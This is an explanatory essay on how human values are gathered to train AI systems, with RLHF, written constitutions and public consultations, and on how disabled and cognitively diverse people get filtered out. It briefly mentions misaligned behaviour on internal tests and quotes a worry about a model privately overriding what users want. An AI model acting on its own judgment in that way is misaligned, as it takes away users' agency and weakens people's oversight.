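# Whose voices count when people's values are collected to train AI systems

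## How do people's values get into an AI system, and where can someone be left out?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, in a stage called pre-training. As Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a model fresh from pre-training tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore train it further to give answers that people would consider good, which requires someone to decide what counts as good.

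Developers get people's values into an AI system partly through value elicitation, which is any procedure that asks people what they want or think is right so that their answers can shape the system. A paid worker who clicks on the better of two chatbot replies is taking part, and so is a citizen who votes on a proposed rule for the chatbot.

These procedures are much easier for some people to take part in than for others. Cognitively diverse people think, learn or communicate in ways that a given task isn't designed for. They include people with intellectual disabilities, autism, dementia, dyslexia or aphasia (a loss of language, often after a stroke). Because of their social position, marginalized people have less say in decisions that affect them. The two groups overlap a good deal, though a prosperous lawyer with dyslexia is cognitively diverse but not obviously marginalized.

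### Comparisons and written principles

The older of the two main routes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that he has saved £600 and wants to buy a drum kit. The developer has the model write two replies. In reply A, the model tells him to speak to his carer before he buys anything. In reply B, it tells him what a kit costs and how much he would have left, and asks whether the neighbours will mind. A person, usually called an annotator, then makes a preference comparison by saying which reply is better.

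If several annotators judged the same pair of responses, the developer combines their judgments, perhaps by majority vote. Any rule that turns many people's answers into one result is called aggregation. The developer uses the combined comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to responses it predicts people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on who made those comparisons.

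The reward model can score replies that no human has seen. This makes the method practical, but it also means a small group of annotators can have a lot of influence, because their choices about drum kits may affect how the language model talks to somebody about moving house. A comparison is also weak evidence. The winning reply only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, so both replies can be bad.

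The other route starts from a document, called a constitution or model specification, in which a developer writes down how a model should behave. The developer then uses the text to train the model or judge its outputs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's early technique, Constitutional AI, in which a model judged its own output against a constitution that people had written and then rewrote the output to fit. Anthropic's model Claude now also uses the constitution to generate practice conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions of Claude. One sentence in the constitution could plausibly influence many training examples. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave.

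OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target to train toward and evaluate against, written mainly for humans to read and debate. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, and warns in *Claude's Constitution* that the text is "optimized for precision over accessibility". Someone who struggles with dense prose will have trouble objecting to either document.

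Developers mix the two routes, and AI systems now produce many of the rankings that annotators used to. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a particular chatbot behavior to a particular group of people.

### One man, eight stages

Derek is an invented forty-four-year-old man with an intellectual disability. He reads a few words, speaks a few more, and communicates mostly by pointing to picture symbols on a tablet. He firmly prefers Reply B about the drum kit, because people have been telling him to ask permission all his life.

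To include opinions like Derek's, a project would have to define a population, recruit people from it, explain the task, collect and clean their answers, aggregate them, turn the result into training material, and check the trained model. Real projects blur or reorder these stages, and Derek can be left out at any of them.

Derek may be excluded before anyone sends an invitation. If the project defines its population as current users of a chatbot, and Derek has never managed to use one, leaving him out doesn't count as an error. A wider definition, such as all adults in Britain, includes him but doesn't require anybody to find out what people like him think. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that a claim to reflect human preferences must state whose preferences define success, since a national average and an estimate for one subgroup are different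 targets even when both come from the same survey. They also point out that the more narrowly a subgroup is defined, the fewer respondents there are to base the estimate on.

Recruitment for preference comparisons has often been narrow. Peking University hired 28 annotators to build one safety dataset, and Anthropic used a small group of contractors for another, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building such a dataset to running a survey, where a narrow sample can bias the results. Some developers also screened for agreement. When OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to Coyne. Derek is unlikely to reach that test because the sign-up form is in writing.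 A lottery that posts letters to random addresses would in principle give him a fairer chance, but his sister opens the post.

Derek then needs instructions. Lambert writes that commercial annotation projects use intricate instruction documents full of corner cases. Short instructions can also be hard to follow. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that an annotator could reasonably wonder whether this meant company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. If professional annotators cannot tell, Derek cannot either, and "harmless" has no obvious picture symbol. He would need a version of the task in symbols, more time, and a person to go through it with him. Help that lets someone form and express a decision that remains their own is called supported decision-making.

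A typical screen for collecting answers shows two blocks of text and a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT so similar in content that anyone would find it hard to choose between them. Derek might press the left-hand button every time because it is on the left. If a supporter acted out the two drum-kit replies for him, he would probably choose at once and with feeling, but the strength of that feeling would be lost. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no way to record a tie, and answers on it were reduced to A or B before they reached the reward model.

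The developer then cleans the data by removing answers that look careless. The usual signs are inconsistency and disagreement with an answer key. Derek chose B on Tuesday and A on Thursday, when he was tired and a different supporter was holding the tablet. A filter based only on consistency will remove him along with the people who clicked at random. Developers have good reason to filter, and some of Derek's answers may really be noise, but the choice of filter changes the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

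Suppose his answer is kept, but nine other people judged the same pair and eight of them preferred Reply A because it sounded responsible. Those eight belong to what might be called the articulate majority, participants who are both numerous and comfortable with the fast, abstract, written tasks that most elicitation uses. Under majority rule, the reward model learns only that A is better. If the developer records the share of votes instead, the data keeps some trace of the disagreement.

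On the document route, people can be left out during drafting. "Don't send me to my sister" is a complaint about a specific kind of treatment, but an editor with four hundred comments to merge will file it under "respect user autonomy". A model that generates practice conversations from that phrase may never generate one about a man with a tablet of symbols and £600.

Checking the trained model should catch some of this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. A complaint that never reached the Model Spec therefore cannot lower the score. Checks against public opinion can miss errors about particular groups. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts an overall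 split of 50–50.

These losses multiply. If Derek had a 90% chance of getting through each of the eight stages, and the chances were independent, he would get through all of them about 43% of the time. With a 50% chance at each stage, he would get through all of them one time in 256. Nobody has measured the real chances, and they are surely not independent, because the same difficulty with text repeatedly gets in his way. Still, fixing one stage doesn't help much if the others stay as they are.

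### Speaking and being spoken for

When people like Derek are missing, a project can recruit them or use someone else's answers in their place. Direct representation means people express their own values, with support if they need it, or choose who speaks for them. Derek can point to the symbols for "tell me" and "my money", or he can ask a friend from his drumming group to present his view at a meeting, which also counts because he chose the friend.

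A human proxy is a relative, carer, professional or advocate who reports what another person values. Derek's sister, for example, fills in the questionnaire for him and writes that he likes to be asked before anyone helps him, which may well be true.

A simulated participant is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to answer as a given person or group would. For example, an engineer can type "answer as a man with an intellectual disability" and get a thousand answers within hours.

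Substitute judgment is a decision that someone else makes in a person's place. For example, Derek's sister decides that the chatbot should always send him to her about money, whatever he would prefer. She can act as a human proxy in some answers on a form and exercise substitute judgment in others, and whoever reads the form may not be able to tell which are which.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 revision in which OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". The passage is about a model in conversation with a user, but the same worry applies to the people who decide what the model will treat as good in the first place, since they too could replace people's wishes instead of reporting them.

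### Asked, counted, obeyed

Much of the argument about representation in AI confuses three questions: whom the developer asks, whose answers are kept after processing, and who makes the decisions. A project can do well on one and badly on another. It might recruit fifty people who use symbols, then discard most of their answers as inconsistent. Or it might keep every answer but give them to a product team that is free to ignore them. A company could also adopt a rule that benefits Derek without asking him anything, such as a firm rule against talking down to users.

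Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators may play. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged of InstructGPT when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The designers may then overrule an annotator whenever they disagree. Annotators may instead supply evidence about some fact or about what their community thinks. It would be irrational for the designers to disregard this evidence, but they still decide how much weight to give it. Or annotators may have authority, so that their verdict binds the designers to some degree because of whom they represent. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group of annotators, and developers who have agreed to be bound.

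The case for including Derek depends on the annotators' role. If they only extend the designers' views, he has no special claim to a place. If they supply evidence about harm, he matters a great deal, because he knows what it is like to have a machine send him to his carer and most annotators don't. If they hold authority, he matters as a member of the public, even if he knows nothing unusual.

Coyne also warns about developers who advertise a process as evidence or authority while keeping control, which makes participants seem responsible for harm when most of the responsibility remains with the developers. Companies currently have the final authority. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from external experts and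 expects to consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. Both companies have also experimented with public input, as in Collective Constitutional AI, where people outside the design team supplied the principles.

### Why not just change the settings?

One objection is that if Derek dislikes how a chatbot treats him, he can tell it to behave differently. Most rules in the October 2026 Model Spec remain defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference.

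The objection is partly right. A model can pick up a preferred tone or style without any formal instruction, and a supporter could ask just once for short sentences. Other defaults, such as those on truthfulness and objectivity, change only with an explicit instruction, and users cannot change the hard rules at all. To change a default deliberately, Derek has to notice it, suspect that it could be different and put the alternative into words, which takes much the same skills as the elicitation did. The people whose views were never reflected in the defaults are therefore likely to be the ones who keep using them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

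Developers can customize the model too, so a company that builds an app for care homes can decide how the model speaks to Derek before he first uses it. Often the user will be someone else. If a housing officer asks a chatbot to draft an assessment of whether Derek could manage a flat on his own, the model follows the officer's instructions and uses its defaults for anything the officer does not mention.

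## Who have AI developers asked so far, and who was filtered out?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked people outside their companies what they want from a chatbot, or from AI in general. Their methods include online votes, surveys and conversations with invited clergy.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the oldest of these exercises. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. The researchers then trained one model on the most widely accepted rules and, for comparison, another on the constitution Anthropic was using at the time.

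In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot replies to contentious requests and explained their rankings. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same participants' answers to make a public dataset of criteria for a good reply, such as "Give a factual reply only."

Anthropic has since interviewed 81,000 Claude users, then surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

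Researchers have also collected preference comparisons from a wider range of people than usual. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators in five countries. The paper describes PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024 with 1,500 annotators, as the most diverse open dataset before Community Alignment. Both datasets drew on far more people than Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, or nearly 1,500 each.

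### Getting an invitation

Huang and colleagues wanted their participants to match American adults in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race, because they depended on the demographic tools of the survey company they hired. They did not match on disability either.

Candidates then answered two screening questions. One asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, with the economy, generative AI, TikTok and the 2024 elections as options. The other asked which news topics they had read about in the last four months. Only people who ticked generative AI both times got an invitation. Someone who used ChatGPT every day but never read news about generative AI would have been screened out.

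The researchers used the screen because their pilots without it had attracted spam, and because they had tried other ways of teaching participants about the subject. The questions were also quite good at catching careless respondents, since the lists didn't show which answer mattered.

Their defense of the sample is weaker. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias it too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had done neither, and having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier requirement to meet than having recently both discussed it and read about it. The sample could match the country on all four traits and still exclude everyone who had missed the news about ChatGPT. The researchers don't report how many people failed the screen, or who they were.

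Familiarity with AI probably changes what people say. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. The gap was similar for cognitive dependency, the fear that people will lose the ability to think for themselves. The survey didn't cover how a chatbot should talk to people, and frequent users may differ from non-users in other ways, so these figures can't show how the screen changed the public's rules. But they suggest that a developer who screens for familiarity will hear from people who are more at ease with AI.

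Anthropic avoided that problem by including people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in November and December 2025 among members of its online panel aged 16 and over. It set quotas within each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. It then weighted the answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the totals matched the population on those traits and on state. YouGov did not include disability in the quotas or the weights.

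The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points, but that measures only chance variation in who was sampled, not whether the panel left people out. If people who cannot manage an online form never join the panel, surveying another 50,000 panel members would not reach them. Weighting makes their absence harder to notice, because other people of the same age and education count for more in their place.

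The 81,000 interviews had a larger sample but a narrower population, since everyone interviewed already used Claude. Derek, the invented man from the previous section who communicates with picture symbols, could in principle have been included in the survey, but he could have been interviewed only if somebody had first helped him use Claude.

OpenAI's 2025 study drew participants from far more countries than either of the American samples. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. But everyone had to read English, and a Kenyan who reads it well enough to compare four chatbot replies is likely to have had more schooling than many of her neighbours. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other entry criteria introduced selection bias. It also reports that participants varied widely in age, gender,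 race, education and experience with AI. That range is useful, but it still leaves out people who can't read English.

According to Zhang and colleagues, 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Meta hired Community Alignment's annotators through a data-labeling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Both datasets include a smaller group balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM's group has 473 people in the United States and Britain, and Community Alignment's has 2,215 people across five countries.

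### Eighty replies to read

Collective Constitutional AI required relatively little effort from participants once they were admitted. Most statements were a single sentence, such as "AI should be easily understandable", and voting took one click. But participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, unless fewer were available. Huang and colleagues introduced this rule to reduce duplicates and nonsense. It probably helped, but it also required the most reading from people who might have had something unusual to add.

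OpenAI's study was much harder work. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 requests, so someone who finished the full set read 80 replies. Hitzig and colleagues also had them rate six criteria for each request from −10 to 10, which added 120 ratings for a full set. A positive number meant that the chatbot should do what the criterion described, a negative number meant that it should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared.

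The scale has an advantage over choosing A or B because it records how strongly people feel, but it can be confusing. One criterion, for a question about rural Senegal, reads "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country." It ended up with a negative rating, which means the chatbot should avoid not mentioning Senegal. Many fluent readers would have to work that out, and a person with aphasia might have a clear opinion about the reply but still choose the wrong end of the scale.

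OpenAI let participants write their explanations in their native language. This helps people who read English but find it hard to write, though it doesn't help those who find writing hard in every language.

Meta's annotators had to read four replies at a time and, after the first exchange, write the next prompt themselves. This was demanding, but it let them bring up subjects that no researcher had thought of. They also explained their choice for 44% of comparisons. Meta trained them, tested their attention and had people audit their explanations. These are sensible checks on paid work, but depending on details such as time limits, they may not distinguish inattentive annotators from attentive ones who need more time.

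### When the right answer isn't on the list

People who can complete the task may still be unable to say what they want. Anthropic's survey asked respondents to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Helping people with disabilities came second at 36%, behind curing diseases at 48%. The announcement gives no separate figures for disabled respondents, so it doesn't show whether they share this hope or what help they want. A person who wanted AI companies to stop treating disability as a problem for AI to solve would have had to choose something else from the list.

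Preference comparisons have the same weakness. A language model usually writes the replies people choose between, and Zhang and colleagues found that models' replies vary much less than people's preferences do.

The researchers began with 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel advice. For each, they prepared three replies, two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them, and added an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model. YouGov then recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each person chose a favourite reply to 20 of the requests.

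The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change ("secular" values), and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely across both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, and the models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

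Suppose two users tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants a reply that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If the developer's model writes four secular replies, the religious user can still choose the best of them, and the reward model will learn that this user likes secular consolation. On average, a set of four ordinary replies included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time.

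The proposed remedy is a simple prompt telling a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", which raised those figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers then tested whether this mattered for training. Starting from PRISM's requests, they had an AI judge pick the reply that best fitted a given value, and trained models on the judge's choices. Training on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, barely shifted the models toward the chosen value. When the judge chose among varied replies from a single model instead, the fine-tuned models beat their untuned versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

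The judge was a language model that agreed with human labels in roughly 86% of test cases on the first dimension and 78% on the second. The experiment therefore shows that varied replies make preferences easier to learn once someone has expressed them, but not how well real annotators express them. It also covers only two very broad dimensions of value. Nobody tested whether a request for "diverse values" produces the reply that Derek wanted about the drum kit. If all four replies had told him to speak to his carer, his choice would not have shown whether he wanted that advice.

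OpenAI's 2025 study partly avoided this problem. For each request, a model first generated several points of view on the ideal answer, then wrote three replies to match them. OpenAI added a fourth, ordinary reply. This should produce more variety than sampling the same model four times, but it can still miss points of view that the model doesn't generate.

### What the organizers threw away

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed 852 of them, about three in four, leaving 275. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or "too badly phrased to be understood." Huang and colleagues don't say how many they removed for each reason. Little was lost if most were duplicates, except a sense of how many people had the same thought, but the loss could be serious if several hundred were badly phrased,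 and it would fall mainly on people who find writing difficult.

The moderators tried to limit this by rewriting statements where they could instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." This helps people who write in fragments. There is also a good case for some clean-up, because confusing statements make the site harder to use for other participants, including slow readers. Asking the writers what they meant would have been better, but that is harder when the organizers know participants only by a random ID.

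Removing irrelevant statements raises a different problem. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model cannot do that, and a request for up-to-date news because changing a constitution would not provide it. By the same logic, they would also have removed "It should read the answers out to me." Much of what disabled people might ask for, such as speech, symbols, larger buttons or more time, concerns the product around the model. Moderators looking for rules about wording would have to delete these requests even if they understood and sympathized with them.

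The researchers then used the votes to narrow down the 275 statements, ranking each by group-aware consensus, a score that falls sharply if one group of like-minded voters rejects a statement. They kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, regardless of how many good ideas the public had. They matched that number partly because they hadn't adapted their training method to a longer or shorter document. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

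Hitzig and colleagues filtered CoVal in a similar way, using language models for much of the sorting. They used the models to remove criteria that didn't follow the instructions, such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". They also removed criteria that contradicted themselves, had little to do with the request, or made no sense, such as "No resignation form updated". About 15,000 criteria remained, covering 986 requests. They don't report how many they removed.

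It's hard to object to removing "+1" from a list of criteria, since nobody could use it to judge a reply. But "I like this" is roughly what Derek would say by pointing at a symbol. Filtering that out would discard his reason, though his ranking of the four replies could still count.

The fuller of CoVal's two versions keeps criteria with spelling mistakes and bad grammar as long as the meaning is usable, including "Present polygyny as a positive of negative." It also keeps criteria that conflict. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written in, so each of those has a rating from only one person. The scoring formula limits this disadvantage by multiplying a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Because the fourth root of 16 is 2, sixteen people who all gave a criterion 10 would have only twice the influence of one person who did.

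The shorter version, CoVal-core, has at most four criteria per prompt, compared with an average of 15.4 in the full version. These are chosen because they are highly rated and compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool." For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it dropped a request for relevant Islamic context, which conflicted with a request to leave out religious commentary. It kept a request for simple analogies, so the process doesn't always work against people who need plain explanations.

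In a follow-up study with 982 people, the two versions predicted the crowd's ranking of new replies about equally well, matching it on 75% and 76% of comparisons. The researchers averaged everyone's rankings before testing the predictions, so the similar scores don't show that the discarded criteria were unimportant. A criterion that mattered to only a few people could be dropped without changing either figure.

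OpenAI's search for changes to the Model Spec had a similar bias by design, because it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd". In one conversation, a researcher inferred from participants' comments that they would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI acknowledges that people cannot read everything as the number of participants grows. It also did not check with participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

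### The disability principle

Despite this filtering, disability still appeared in the results of Collective Constitutional AI. Three statements about disabled people passed moderation, and after the vote the researchers merged them into one principle. It favours the reply that is most understanding of disabled people and most "adaptable, accessible, and flexible" for them. The public's constitution also had a principle in favour of clear, easily understood answers. Anthropic's own constitution of the time had principles against discrimination but nothing specific about accessibility.

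The trained models also differed. Huang and colleagues tested them on BBQ, a set of questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether a model would fill the gap with a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful but judged the public's model very slightly worse on harmlessness.

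This is the best evidence so far that a broad public exercise can benefit disabled people without recruiting them specifically. But bias fell on every dimension, so the new principle cannot be the whole explanation, and the researchers say only that the emphasis on accessibility "may explain" the larger drop. BBQ also measures stereotypes about disabled people, not whether they can use the model, so a chatbot could answer every question correctly and still give Derek paragraphs he cannot read.

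No one knows who wrote the three statements, either. They may have come from disabled people, their relatives, or others who thought it was decent to include disabled people. Huang and colleagues deliberately didn't break down the results by demographic group, because they wanted to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming that a few people "spoke for" everyone like them. Both are good reasons, but the researchers also concede that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalized people are adequately represented.

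The researchers wrote 21 example statements to start the vote. One of them, "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities," is not among the 75 principles, presumably because it divided participants too much. Participants did accept a rule about being accessible to disabled people.

### Where the answers went

Collective Constitutional AI has the clearest connection to training, because Huang and colleagues used the public's principles to train a research model and measured the result. On a test of how well models reflect American political opinion, this model scored two to three percentage points lower than the comparison model for every political group. The researchers think it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may well have wanted this, since many of their principles called for objectivity.

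PRISM and Community Alignment are open datasets, so any developer can train on them. OpenAI's 2025 study led to changes in the Model Spec, which OpenAI uses as a target for training. Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal primarily as a tool for diagnosis and research, useful for audits and controlled training experiments. They used it to compare existing models.

Anthropic's survey and interviews informed the company, but Anthropic doesn't link either to a change in Claude's training. It says public input is critical, and it presents its policy proposals, such as those on safety testing, as relevant to the findings. One finding was that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

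The talks with scholars and clergy were more directly connected to the model. Anthropic hopes they might inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the behaviors it tests. One session has already led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, and Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests, but Anthropic does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

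Asking scholars about character is legitimate, and Anthropic doesn't present them as a sample of the public. But the scholars could explain an idea, hear a reply and develop it with people who were able to try it out, whereas the survey's respondents could only tick boxes. Anthropic plans to include civic institutions in its next round of talks. Disabled people's organizations could count as civic institutions, but they would have to be invited.

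It is less clear what the public contributed to OpenAI's latest rules. When it released an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider "much more broad public input" in future. In March 2026, OpenAI listed efforts to gather "democratic inputs" among the sources of past changes. The October 2026 revision gives models more responsibility for working out what people want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

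Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of that announcement, mentions that OpenAI learns from feedback but names no particular consultation. The 2025 participants may still have had some influence, since OpenAI had promised to include the changes it adopted from their answers in its next release. The revision also drops most of the detailed style guidance so that models can adapt to each person's preferences. Derek might therefore get short sentences without OpenAI surveying anyone about sentence length, but only if he already uses the chatbot.

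In the table below, "not a sampling trait" means the organizers did not use disability to select or balance participants. Some organizers may still have asked participants about it.

| Exercise | Who was sampled | Language and literacy demands | Was disability recorded? | What was discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, by Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI | Read short English statements; normally vote on 30 before adding one | Not a sampling trait; no results by demographic group | 852 of 1,127 statements in moderation, then those below the consensus cut-off |
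| 2025 study, by OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Read English; rank four replies to each of 5–20 requests; explain in native language | Unclear; the traits OpenAI names are age, gender, race, education and AI use | Preferences not widely shared; some proposed changes |
| CoVal, by Hitzig and colleagues | The same participants | As above, plus six ratings per request from −10 to 10 | As above | Unclear, contradictory or irrelevant criteria, number not given; core version keeps at most four per request |
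| Public survey, by Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, from an online panel | Complete an online questionnaire with lists of up to 20 items | In neither quotas nor weights | Not stated |
| User interviews, by Anthropic | 81,000 Claude users worldwide | Take part in an in-depth interview through Anthropic's software | Not stated | Not stated |
| Talks, by Anthropic | Invited scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists | Discuss ethics and character in the abstract | Not stated | Not stated |
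| PRISM, as described by Zhang and colleagues | 1,500 annotators, including a balanced group of 473 in the US and UK | 99% of comparisons in English; written feedback on conversations | Not a sampling trait for the balanced group | Not stated |
| Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Five languages; read four replies at a time and write prompts | Not a sampling trait for the balanced group | Unclear; checks included attention tests and human audits |

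## Why should people speak for themselves, and when is that not enough?

No AI developer in the previous section reported using disability to choose or balance its participants. A careful developer could still read the research on intellectual disability and write a firm rule against condescension without ever meeting anyone like Derek. The disability rights movement has argued for decades that this isn't enough, even when the rule is good.

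### "Nothing about us without us"

Charlton (1998) took the title of *Nothing About Us Without Us* from a slogan he recalls first hearing in 1993 from two South African activists, William Rowland and Michael Masutha, who were among the leaders of the organization Disabled People South Africa. They had picked it up at an international conference, where somebody from Eastern Europe used it. Charlton, a disabled activist himself, quotes the American campaigner Ed Roberts as saying "when others speak for you, you lose," and reads the slogan as a demand for control.

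The slogan combines three claims. Disabled people know things about their lives that others don't. Speaking for someone who could speak for themselves wrongs them, even if the speaker gets everything right. And people who decide on behalf of others tend to serve their own interests.

For *Nothing About Us Without Us*, Charlton interviewed more than fifty activists in ten countries, but he admits that people with mental and cognitive disabilities, the largest category of disabled people, are mostly missing from the book.

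### Whom governments have to ask

The same principle is now part of international law. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to closely consult and actively involve disabled people in decisions that concern them. Governments must do this through organizations that represent disabled people.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 7* (2018), interprets the duty to consult disabled people as covering general laws and public budgets as well as disability policy. A government that skips consultation because it claims a measure won't affect disabled people disproportionately has to prove that claim. Officials should consult early and afterwards explain, in a form people can understand, how they took the answers into account.

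The convention binds governments rather than AI companies, but a company could borrow the Committee's test of who counts as a representative. An organization *of* disabled people is led, directed and governed by disabled people, who also make up a clear majority of its members. An organization *for* disabled people provides services or advocates on their behalf, and may put its own interests first. Suppose a developer asks the charity that runs Derek's housing how a chatbot should answer his question about the drum kit. The charity's staff might sincerely recommend that he check with them first, but the developer should be suspicious of that advice because the staff will have to deal with the noise complaints.

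The Committee gives organizations of relatives a role when disabled people want their families' support. These organizations are supposed to help their disabled relatives speak and to promote supported decision-making. The Committee also maintains that people with every type of impairment, including intellectual disabilities, "can effectively and fully participate," which some parents think is plainly false.

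### What an insider would notice

In 1993 US Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag by attaching an amendment to an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected so forcefully that enough colleagues changed their votes to kill the measure. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, uses the episode to show what shared experience can add. Moseley-Braun noticed the patent because of her life experience, though she had probably never mentioned it in a campaign and no voter would have punished her for missing it.

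A model specification contains many sentences whose problems its drafters could miss in the same way. For example, "Encourage users to consult someone they trust before a large purchase" sounds kind to most people, but Derek would know at once what it meant for him.

But experience doesn't automatically become knowledge. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, an essay on who gets to speak for marginalized people, cites philosopher Briana Toole's point that a person's social position only puts them in a position to know. Suffering can also make people short-sighted, and Táíwò warns that "oppression is not a prep school." Charlton wrote that activists proclaimed that they knew what was best for themselves and their community, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Derek knows what it is like to be sent to his sister about money, but he may not know whether a chatbot that never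 did so would help swindlers.

Táíwò's account of the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how the two sorts of knowledge can be combined. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a doctored report that left out two contaminated samples. The residents were right, but they needed tests to measure the lead. They worked with outside scientists, handed out sample kits to their neighbours and exposed the report. Similarly, Derek can tell that a reply talks down to him, but he would need an engineer to find out which rule or batch of training data was responsible.

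Outsiders can learn a good deal too. Mansbridge accepts that right-handed people can pick up many of the concerns of left-handers by reading, and by talking and living with them. A developer could similarly learn about disabled people's concerns from their memoirs and from research interviews. This works less well when an issue is so new that nobody has written about it.

### Do representatives look after their own?

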